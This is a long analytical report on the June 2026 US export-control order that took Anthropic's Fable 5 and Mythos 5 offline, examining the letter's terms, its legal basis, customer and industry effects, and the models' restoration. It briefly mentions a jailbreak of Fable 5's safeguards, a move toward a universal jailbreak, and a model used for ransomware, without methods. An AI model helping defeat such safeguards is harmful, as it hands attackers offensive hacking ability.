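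The government's best argument is that even a small hole in Fable 5's safeguards might be a sign of a larger one, whatever particular flaws Fable 5 found. Someone who completely defeats those safeguards gets the hacking ability of Mythos 5, which they couldn't get by doing the same to GPT-5.5. An official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had reached. The UK institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak made the worry about a larger hole reasonable. But that progress was public on launch day, and Amazon's finding, as Anthropic and Moussouris describe it, added little to it. The finding was a good reason to test Fable 5 further, but a poor reason to give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw it.

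## What the 12 June letter required, and why the models went offline for everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It did not require the company to switch off either model, and it allowed Americans in the United States to keep using both. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. no customer anywhere could use either model.

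Neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department released the text. Reuters saw a copy on Monday 15 June, and Bloomberg published the letter the next day, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

### The terms of the letter

Lutnick signed the letter and addressed it to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reproduces the main sentence from Bloomberg's copy. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models. Most of these phrases have technical meanings.

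The letter names Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, though its main sentence refers more loosely to "the Mythos or Fable models". Anthropic took the letter to cover only those two and kept its other models running.

The licence requirement applied to every kind of transfer in the export rules. Cyber Security News lists them in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. An export sends the model out of the United States, a re-export moves it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes it to someone else in the same foreign country. These categories suit a machine or a computer file. For example, Anthropic would export Fable 5 by copying its weights to a data centre in Ireland, and re-export it by moving that copy to Japan. The letter also covered deemed exports and their counterpart abroad, deemed re-exports, such as when a Brazilian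 working in Ireland gets the technology there.

Ordinary users send requests to a server and get answers back, without ever receiving a copy of the model. Mayer Brown read the letter as treating this kind of access as a transfer too, which Commerce had not done before. Whether the law allows that is disputed, but Anthropic acted as if it did.

Lutnick restricted transfers to any "foreign person", a term that includes companies incorporated abroad but, as Harvard Law Review explained, excludes US citizens and lawful residents. Anthropic and much of the press wrote "foreign nationals" instead, which wrongly suggests that a German with a green card lost her right to use the models. The restriction also applied to "any destination worldwide", so Anthropic needed a licence to serve an American on holiday in Rome.

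To get a licence, Anthropic had to apply through BIS's online portal and mention the letter in the additional information box. An individual licence normally covers particular transactions with particular recipients, which works for a manufacturer with a few dozen foreign buyers but not for a consumer service with millions. Lutnick explained how to apply, but apparently not what would persuade his department to approve an application. On 18 June, two House Democrats and two House Republicans wrote to ask him which criteria he would use to grant a licence or withdraw the requirement (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

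Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic also had to worry that each answer to a foreign user might count as a separate violation.

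The requirement had no end date. It would last until BIS sent another letter changing or withdrawing it, which BIS did 18 days later.

Lutnick mentioned the risk from foreign military intelligence, but Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, presumably because he didn't say what had convinced officials that the danger was real. In the reported text, he also didn't say what Anthropic had to change in Fable 5 to get the controls lifted.

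### Is-informed letters before June 2026

Agencies often change their rules by publishing a proposal and inviting comments, and every company can then read the result. With an is-informed letter, BIS instead writes privately to one company, and the licence requirement starts immediately, as Rozenshtein explained.

The tool makes most sense when the government knows something about a buyer that the seller doesn't. A US firm selling chip-making equipment to a factory in China may not know that the factory supplies a weapons programme. BIS can stop the sale without telling the factory or the public what it has found out.

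These letters often come before broader public restrictions, according to Just Security. In August 2022, for example, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it by letter to get a licence before sending its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. About six weeks later, BIS published rules on advanced chips for the whole industry. Commerce had typically used such letters to stop sales to specific buyers, but the one to Anthropic restricted access for nearly everyone in the world who wasn't American.

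The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS can issue an is-informed letter without their approval. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the 12 June letter had not gone through an interagency review, S&P Global reported. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit. Anthropic, however, says CAISI thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards.

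Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. He had a point, even though officials can't spend months collecting comments before they act if they think a dangerous tool is already in public hands. That urgency justifies sending the letter first, but not leaving other developers to guess whether the same rule applies to them.

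### Three people send a request

Suppose a Canadian engineer on a work visa in California, a US citizen in Ohio and a customer in Paris each ask Fable 5 to correct a formula in a spreadsheet.

Anthropic needs a licence to answer the customer in Paris, whatever passport she holds, because France is a foreign destination. It also needs one to answer the engineer, who is in the United States but has neither citizenship nor a green card, so the answer is a deemed export to Canada. It doesn't need a licence to answer the man in Ohio. Whether a request is harmless doesn't matter, because the licence requirement applied to the model regardless of how people used it.

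Anthropic, however, sees email addresses, payment details and internet addresses, not passports. The internet address will usually show that one request comes from France, although people can disguise where they are. But Anthropic can't tell the engineer from the man in Ohio. Both may have American bank cards and American internet connections, and neither has told Anthropic their citizenship. If Anthropic answers the man in Ohio, it will also answer the engineer and break the rule. The only way to be sure of refusing the engineer is to refuse everyone in the country.

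Business customers made this even harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* pointed out that many companies connect Anthropic's models to their own software. A request may therefore come from a program rather than from a person using Anthropic's app. For example, an insurer in Ohio might send thousands of requests a day on behalf of staff in three countries, and Anthropic might see only one American account.

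### Whether Anthropic could have kept some users online

According to Mayer Brown's summary, Anthropic's position was that it couldn't block only foreign persons on short notice, so it probably could have done so with more time.

The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka argued that the shutdown would have been much smaller if Anthropic collected its users' nationality, which it doesn't. That is true, but hardly any consumer service asks for a passport. Asking users to tick a box declaring their nationality would have been quick, but Anthropic would have been relying on the honesty of people with good reason to lie, while facing the penalties itself. Employers would have had an unpleasant job too, and Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* imagined global law firms having to use citizenship rather than role to decide which lawyers may use which tools.

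Mythos 5 was an easier case because only a small number of organisations had it, and Anthropic knew who they were. Defence contractors already keep foreign staff away from controlled technology, so some of these organisations could have promised in writing that only US citizens and green-card holders would use the model. Anthropic couldn't have arranged this on a Friday evening, but Mythos 5 stayed off for two weeks. Commerce first relaxed the controls on 26 June, for selected users of Mythos 5.

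But Lutnick may not have wanted a partial shutdown. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the call, reported that Amodei told him that evening, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes the exchange. Lutnick's answer fits with officials' demand at 1 p.m. that Anthropic take both models down.

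If the report is accurate, nationality was mainly a legal means of getting the models withdrawn. Export law lets the Commerce Department control what goes to foreigners, but gives it no obvious power to stop Americans from using an American product in the United States. Commerce could still cut off Americans' access by imposing a rule about foreigners that Anthropic had no way of applying only to them.

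Mowshowitz considered a much bolder response, in which Anthropic would have kept answering everyone and argued that the letter covered only exports of the model, which never leaves its servers. He thought a literal reading of the law might support this but called it "absolutely bonkers" as a strategy. It's hard to disagree, since the company would have risked criminal penalties by relying on an untested argument against officials who had just told it that the model was a national security threat.

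### How long Anthropic had

Accounts differ on when the 90 minutes Anthropic was given to comply began. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that they began when the letter arrived. Axios' source at Anthropic said they began with the 1 p.m. call, and Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the letter. The earlier start is more likely, because 90 minutes from the letter's arrival at 5:21 p.m. would have ended before 7 p.m., about three hours before users lost access, and officials don't seem to have accused Anthropic of missing the deadline.

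Anthropic probably had 90 minutes to withdraw the models voluntarily, did not do so, and then received an order that required immediate compliance. Anthropic took about four and a half hours to comply.

### Staff, customers and cyber defenders

The order also applied to Anthropic's own employees. Axios reported that many of the company's foreign-born workers need the models for their jobs. Some of them presumably have citizenship or green cards, which exempt them from the order. Anthropic hasn't said how many employees the order affected. Rozenshtein pointed out that the order might lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

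Commerce seems to have recognised this, because on 26 June it exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. But the exemption covered only Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown. For four more days, those employees could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence for the version with more.

Anthropic said that it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people", though that is probably the number who could have used it, since it had been out for only three days. Most of them lost only an improvement, because Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Businesses that had already built Fable 5 into their products had more to do. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every program that called either model, including any that switched to Anthropic's newest model automatically, and to disable or redirect it. It also told them to check that the replacement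 model met their own rules and their promises to customers.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that AI moves so fast that a company can't win back the ground it loses during a suspension. This argument would be stronger if its competitors had kept the model, but they had lost it too. But Legion's Canadian developers, who work from Canada, would have lost access even if Anthropic had found a way to keep serving Americans.

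The shutdown's harm to cyber defenders is harder to judge. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said companies had been using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities and test their defences. She warned that they had limited time to prepare before attackers learned to make full use of such models, and that the order shortened that time. Mowshowitz thought the government had no reason to include Mythos 5, because the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5. He thought leaving Mythos 5 out would have let Project Glasswing continue.

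These worries are reasonable, but nobody has published a count of flaws that went unfound or unpatched because of the order. Only a few of Glasswing's members had Mythos 5. Anthropic's promise that its other models would stay available seems to include Mythos Preview, the model the project began with. By June the members' main difficulty was patching flaws, which depends on human maintainers as well as on the model.

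### Anthropic's response

Anthropic announced the shutdown in a public statement the same evening. It apologised to customers, called the order a "misunderstanding" and promised to try to restore access quickly. It didn't sue, although in March it had gone to court five days after receiving the Pentagon's formal letter. This time it needed the department's cooperation to get its best models back online, and Mowshowitz argued that a lawsuit would mostly end the chance of a political settlement.

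Anthropic objected to the standard it thought the government was applying. It did not believe a narrow jailbreak was enough reason to recall a model. It said every developer's safeguards are open to such jailbreaks, so the same standard, "applied across the industry", would stop essentially all new releases by frontier developers. Its own approach was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very difficult to find, and then watch for people using them. It had begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, even though customers disliked it.

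Anthropic's argument works if the standard was "no narrow jailbreaks". But if the standard applied only to models at the level of Mythos or above, as the official who spoke to Axios suggested, it would have stopped only Anthropic in June, and other developers later as their models caught up. Anthropic expected them to catch up within 6 to 12 months of April. Lutnick hadn't stated a standard, so the company had to guess what it was arguing against.

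Anthropic said it wanted the government to have the power to block a release, but under a law and through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had made this case on 10 June, two days before the letter, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists the four risks he wanted them to test for: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He thought the government should be able to block a model if this testing showed unacceptable risks, but he also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

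Officials could fairly answer that they had to use export controls because Congress had passed no such law, but that doesn't explain why they couldn't give Anthropic their evidence in writing.

### The open letter and the rest of the industry

The security professionals addressed their open letter, dated Sunday 14 June, to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. They asked for an end to the controls and a new process for assessing the risks of AI, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, and PYMNTS later counted more than 120.

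Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, who wrote the letter, told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States and setting up models they could run themselves. "They are laughing at us in Beijing right now," he said. He didn't say how many companies were doing this, but the precaution was sensible for any business that had just lost access to a supplier's best product on a Friday night.

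Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security firm ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that the controls would only hold the United States back, since criminals ignore export rules. He described using a weaker Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" as evidence that the danger wasn't confined to the newest models. This supports his view that the government had singled out the wrong thing, but it could also persuade an official to restrict more models.

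OpenAI was the developer with the most obvious interest in the precedent, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said nothing publicly about the order by 18 June. The day before, he had sat beside Trump at a G7 meeting in France, with Amodei across the table.

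## Whether the Commerce Department had the legal power

Anthropic obeyed the order of 12 June rather than test it in court, so the government never had to defend it before a judge. On 15 June, before the letter was public, Rozenshtein thought its legal framework "facially plausible". The criticism got sharper once the text was out. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that it was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. (An API is the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model.)

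Export law gives the Commerce Department a strong claim to control copies of an AI model but a much weaker claim to control its use. Nearly everyone who lost access to Fable 5 was a user, so cutting them off depended on the weaker claim.

### The provisions Lutnick cited

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on one section of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) and one section of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

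Section 4817 of the Act covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that older control lists have missed. Under the text on FindLaw, the president runs a process in which several departments identify such technologies, and the Commerce Secretary then controls their export. He can publish regulations or use "interim controls", such as "informing a person that a license is required". Lutnick cited this power, in subsection (b)(1), and treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as technologies it covers. Cyber Security News reported that Commerce had never used it against an AI model on the market.

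Section 744.22 of the regulations, as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a company to get a licence to send anything it knows will go to the military intelligence services of about ten countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Under subsection (b), BIS can also notify a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an "unacceptable risk" that the item will end up with one of those services, even if the company doesn't know that it will. Lutnick warned of that risk, Freifeld reported, and required a licence for exports worldwide.

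The statute has no geographical limit, but it covers only technology that the departments have identified. The military-intelligence rule covers any item under BIS's jurisdiction and doesn't require other departments to agree, but it protects against only those ten or so countries. Commerce can't combine the two, so at least one of them has to authorise the whole order on its own. Neither can do so unless answering a user's question counts as an export.

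### Whether a model is technology

In export law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as the drawings a factory needs to make a turbine blade. Mayer Brown pointed out that Lutnick never named the item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed to develop, produce or use. The firm also thought that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The definition in the regulations does include the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, before AI models like these existed.

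The government could fairly reply that this distinction is artificial. A model is little more than its weights and the code that runs them, so anyone who gets a copy of Fable 5's weights has Fable 5. Weights probably are technology, according to both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review. If so, Commerce could stop Anthropic from sending the weights to a data centre in Ireland or giving them to a foreign employee in California, but customers never receive the weights.

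The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for Anthropic's own foreign researchers, at least those who work directly with the weights. The government wasn't worried about these researchers, and Commerce exempted them for Mythos 5 when it first relaxed the order. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the Biden White House, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that the administration had also generally exempted foreign nationals inside the United States from its controls on emerging technology, because it worried about the effect on American business.

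### Whether using a model is an export

BIS had issued three opinions on cloud computing, in which customers use a provider's computers over the internet. All three favoured the providers.

In October 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security received a question about renting out computing power. It answered in January 2009 that this service was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). The provider therefore didn't have to ask about customers' nationality. In 2026 Anthropic had to switch off two models because it didn't know its customers' nationality.

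Under the January 2011 opinion, foreign staff who maintain a provider's servers don't receive a deemed export of the customers' data on them, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013) explains that BIS relied on its earlier reasoning that a provider isn't an exporter if it ships nothing. But the staff would still need a licence to see other controlled software or technology, so the opinion wouldn't help a foreign engineer who handles Fable 5's weights.

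The closest precedent for AI is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which covers software that customers use on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS found "no export of software" when a foreigner sends data to a server in the United States and gets processed data back, which is much like asking Fable 5 a question. The company also asked about foreign governments using restricted encryption software. BIS saw no basis for requiring a licence if they merely used it on an American server.

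These opinions don't settle the matter, though. BIS wrote in 2014 that "there may be export of technology in this context", without saying when. The customers in the 2009 opinion ran their own programs on rented machines, out of the provider's sight, whereas Anthropic supplies the ability that worried the government. BIS had also warned that different facts might lead to a different answer. Still, the opinions remained on its website and the industry relied on them, as Mayer Brown noted. A private letter to one company was a poor way to announce a change of position.

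The government could make a better case based on what the models write. Rozenshtein suggested that some answers might be technology, because they contain information needed to develop or use tools for cyberattacks. If Mythos 5 explains to a customer in Paris how to build such a tool, Anthropic has arguably exported the explanation, just as if it had emailed a manual. This fits the possibility that BIS left open in 2014.

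But that theory covers only dangerous answers. It can't justify requiring a licence to correct a spreadsheet formula unless Anthropic's safeguards were so unreliable that any foreign user might get a dangerous answer, a point on which the two sides disagreed. Harvard Law Review raised two further objections. First, Lutnick restricted the models themselves and didn't mention particular answers. Second, BIS has taken the position that "theoretical or potential access" to technology isn't a release of it, so an answer that nobody has asked for yet wouldn't count as a release.

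Harvard Law Review expected Commerce to base its argument instead on distillation, which is training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. If a foreign company can extract a model's abilities this way, giving it access could be seen as a slow transfer of the model.

The export rules already deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code, which people mostly can't read. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back from object code to source code, but the rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review saw no reason to treat distillation more strictly. Distillation also takes far more questions than an ordinary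 user asks, so the distillation argument might support a limit on bulk use by foreign companies, but not a ban on a single question.

When Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June, it still used "access" and "export" as if they meant the same thing. Lutnick wrote that certain partners could now "access" Mythos 5, and that Anthropic therefore no longer needed a licence to "export" it to them, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

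### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been working to close this gap before the order. The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA to let Commerce regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over a network. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill covers access from somewhere other than the item's physical location if that access poses a serious risk to national security.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced a Senate version the month before (WTF Vote, *Remote Access Security Act*). In August the House bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee (PolicySoup, *Remote Access Security Act*). It will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

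Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both took the bill as a sign that Commerce doesn't already have this power. The bill is reasonable evidence of that but not proof, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and a House vote in 2026 can't establish what Congress meant in 2018. But the bill and BIS's own opinions together make the government's position hard to defend. The order probably went beyond the law where it applied to ordinary users.

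### Whether a rule about ten countries can cover the world

Even if a court held that using a model is an export, Commerce would still have to explain why a rule about a few hostile intelligence services allowed it to block a hospital in Paris from using the model.

The explanation would be that a ban on Russian customers alone would have achieved little. The rule applies to services such as Russia's GRU "wherever located", and a GRU officer could open an account through a front company in France, which Anthropic had no reliable way of detecting. The law firm Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis.

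That is a respectable argument for broad controls, but it justifies far too much. An officer who can pose as a French customer can also pose as an American one, on any online service. If that risk were enough, BIS could require a licence for foreign use of almost any American software. The rule also uses the phrase "specific exports". Lutnick named one company and two models, but he covered every transfer to every foreign person, a reach Mayer Brown called "without precedent". Phillips-Robins wrote that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products".

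The rule is also a poor match for the threat. It does not cover criminals who break into computers for money, and a separate section covers civilian spy agencies. Harvard Law Review noted that Lutnick also did not explain in his letter what military intelligence services would do with the models.

Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for a licence, but the rule made approval unlikely. BIS reviews these applications with a "presumption of denial", and the applicant has to include everything it knows about the military-intelligence user. Those terms make sense for a sale of radio equipment to the GRU. Applied literally to the hospital in Paris, they would have required information about a spy agency unconnected to the hospital, and the application would probably have been refused. Commerce eventually spared Anthropic's customers this process by exempting a list of organisations by letter after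 evaluating the "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

### Interagency review and public notice

Section 4817 avoids the geographical problem, but Commerce seems to have skipped the process that the section requires. The departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State must take part in identifying an emerging technology. They must consider whether other countries are developing it, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would keep it from spreading. The process must also include a public comment period.

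All of this was in dispute in June. Anthropic, for example, said that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the results in Amazon's report, which is the kind of evidence the process is meant to collect.

Commerce's defence would rest on the word "interim". Congress expressly allowed the department to inform one person that a licence is required, which suggests that lawmakers expected some controls to start quickly. Taking comments for several weeks before acting does little to address a danger that is already online.

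But the text allows interim controls only on "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out the process for identifying technologies. On the natural reading, the departments first identify a technology, and BIS can then send letters while it drafts the full regulations. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) similarly described the new law as requiring an interagency process that follows "regular order". To rely on this section, Commerce would have to point to an earlier process that had identified models like Fable 5.

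On 18 June, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, all members of the House, raised the problem in twelve questions to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public process and, if not, what allowed it to bypass that process. (They cited the wrong subsection for the process.) They also asked for the factual basis for the military-intelligence risk, the technical tests behind it, and the names of the agencies and contractors that had taken part. They asked whether Commerce had tested every developer's models against the same standard. They requested answers by 26 June and offered to hear classified material in private.

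Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, testified in July that the letter hadn't needed an interagency review because other departments don't have to approve is-informed letters, S&P Global reported. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about the reported call from Amazon's chief executive, Kessler declined to confirm or deny it.

Kessler's answer is sound for the military-intelligence rule, which requires only that BIS notify the company. It doesn't address section 4817, which depends on whether the departments had identified the technology beforehand. If they hadn't, Commerce can't use section 4817, which applies worldwide, and has only the military-intelligence rule, which covers about ten countries.

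### Powers that might have fitted better

BIS can also regulate what Americans do for certain foreigners, even when nothing crosses a border, as the 2009 opinion mentioned. A cloud provider that exports nothing may still need a licence if it knows that its service will help build missiles in certain countries. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added controls on Americans' support for foreign military intelligence. Congress widened the underlying power in December 2022 to cover "specific foreign military, security, or intelligence services", and BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed rules to use the wider power.

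Commerce could have used this power to forbid Anthropic to serve the GRU without settling whether using a model is an export. But the power concerns particular foreign intelligence services, so Commerce couldn't have used it to withdraw Fable 5 from the rest of the world.

Treasury's sanctions reach further in one respect, since its Russia sanctions already cover some "cloud-based services". According to the Harvard Law Review, sanctions law is nevertheless an even weaker legal basis. An existing emergency order on information technology may not help, because it was meant to keep dangerous foreign products out of the United States. Sanctions law also protects the free flow of information.

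### Arguments from free speech

The Berman Amendment stops the president from using emergency economic powers to block trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the order, argued that Fable 5 counts as informational material. According to the Harvard Law Review, this is arguable for both the model and its answers, but the export regulations do not contain the same limit on the government's power.

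Section 4817, which gives Commerce its emerging-technology power, doesn't let the Secretary use that power to control any technology described in the section of sanctions law that contains the Berman Amendment. So if Fable 5's answers are informational materials, Commerce couldn't use the power to restrict them. The military-intelligence rule has no matching exception.

The government could reasonably have replied that Treasury applies the exemption to materials that already exist, such as a printed book, while Fable 5 writes each answer on request. A court might also have seen working exploit code as more like a tool than a publication. But these arguments are much weaker for a legal memo or a children's story, which the order also covered.

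Harvard Law Review pointed to another exception, for software that is already widely available to the public. It said Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exception, and traced both exceptions to First Amendment values. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people before the order. Commerce could answer that the company had offered only access, not the software itself. That answer would be awkward, because the order depended on treating access as a transfer of the model.

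Another possible constitutional claim was that Commerce had violated the First Amendment, which forbids officials to punish a company for what it says. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in August that the Pentagon had done this to Anthropic by labelling it a supply-chain risk. "The record is slim," she wrote of the documents the government had produced to justify its actions. A similar claim against Commerce would have needed evidence that Lutnick sent his letter because of Anthropic's views.

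### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion was the customer most likely to get these questions in front of a judge. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to set the order aside, and said it would seek a preliminary order to stop enforcement in the meantime. Anthropic wasn't a party to the suit. When The Next Web asked for comment, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership".

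Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded Commerce's authority under ECRA and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). ECRA exempts decisions made under it from the law that people normally use to challenge a federal agency's reasoning. Legion therefore had to argue that Commerce lacked the power to issue the order, because showing that the department had judged the risk badly wouldn't have been enough.

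Legion had a strong case on that point, but it dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court ruled on that question. In Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Legion's lawyers pointed out that Commerce had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, so another customer may yet have to bring the same case.

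### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

Commerce sent the letter only to Anthropic, though rivals' models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Just Security wrote that it was unclear why the department had chosen Anthropic and suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat publicly. CEPA, a think tank, objected that officials had used a legal tool meant for foreign adversaries against an American company that was already fighting the administration in court.

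Some officials disliked Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and wrote of throwing the company out of the Pentagon that "every passing day proves why that was the right move." McGuire, who thought the administration was right to start regulating AI, saw "deep personal animosity" between the two sides and wondered whether the same would have happened to OpenAI or Google. Lutnick addressed his later letters to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, instead of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Spencer Fane took this as a sign that the two sides were working around a personal quarrel.

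But officials also had reasons that would have applied to any company in Anthropic's position. Anthropic was the only developer that had released a model of this class to the public. The administration says it asked the company to act before issuing the order. David Sacks said the jailbreak gave users a working "cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic disputes that account, but the account would explain the order without any grudge. Commerce officials also met Anthropic's technical staff on 15 June, the first working day after the letter, and talks continued almost daily, which suggests that the aim was not to keep the models off the market for good.

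Reports about the government's wider plans conflict. Rozenshtein cited one that said the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. A day later, The Information reported that officials had spent recent months considering a system for controlling AI through export laws, according to Gizmodo. If so, officials were already looking for a way to apply these laws to the whole industry, and Anthropic was the first company to give them an opportunity to do so.

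The best available comparison is with OpenAI, whose new models the government also restricted two weeks later. That makes it unlikely that hostility to Anthropic was the whole explanation. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order backed by criminal penalties. Part of the difference is that Anthropic's models were already out and OpenAI agreed to wait. The government's bad relationship with Anthropic may explain some of the rest, especially how quickly Friday's talks turned into an order. A lawsuit could have forced Commerce to produce its internal records, as Anthropic's case against the Pentagon did, but Legion's suit ended before that happened.

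## How Anthropic's models were released again, and on what conditions

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of American organisations to use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new safety classifier. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls.

### The talks

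Anthropic sent Tom Brown, its co-founder and chief compute officer, to meet Lutnick and other senior officials. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background, which reduced friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz (2026) for *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Amodei had refused the Pentagon's terms in February and, by the administration's account, had refused to withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June, so it made sense to send someone else. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns.

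That was hard to do while the two sides disagreed about how serious Amazon's jailbreak was and had no common way of measuring it. Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026) reported that they had started work on a framework for judging the severity of security flaws in new models, which would also guide decisions about when the government should intervene.

### The letter of 26 June

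Lutnick wrote to Brown on 26 June that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. An annex to the letter listed the partners. Semafor counted more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to these organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees.

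The part about foreign employees made most of the legal difference. Anthropic had never needed a licence to serve an American company's American staff, but it couldn't tell them apart from their foreign colleagues. For the American organisations on the approved list, employees' nationality no longer mattered. An American hospital that wasn't on the list still had no Mythos 5, although the June order had never forbidden Anthropic to serve the hospital's American staff.

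The list left out Anthropic's foreign partners. About 200 firms had access to Mythos models through Project Glasswing in early June, Wingrove and Metz reported, and the programme had members in more than 15 countries. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that every organisation approved on 26 June was American. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI.

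Lutnick didn't mention Fable 5, and wrote that his other requirements "remain in effect until further notice", as Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reported. He also wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the chance that a model ends up with the wrong people. This may explain why Mythos 5 was released first, even though it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Limiting access to a list of known organisations reduces the risk of diversion. Almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so its safety depended much more on its safeguards, and Amazon had found a way around them.

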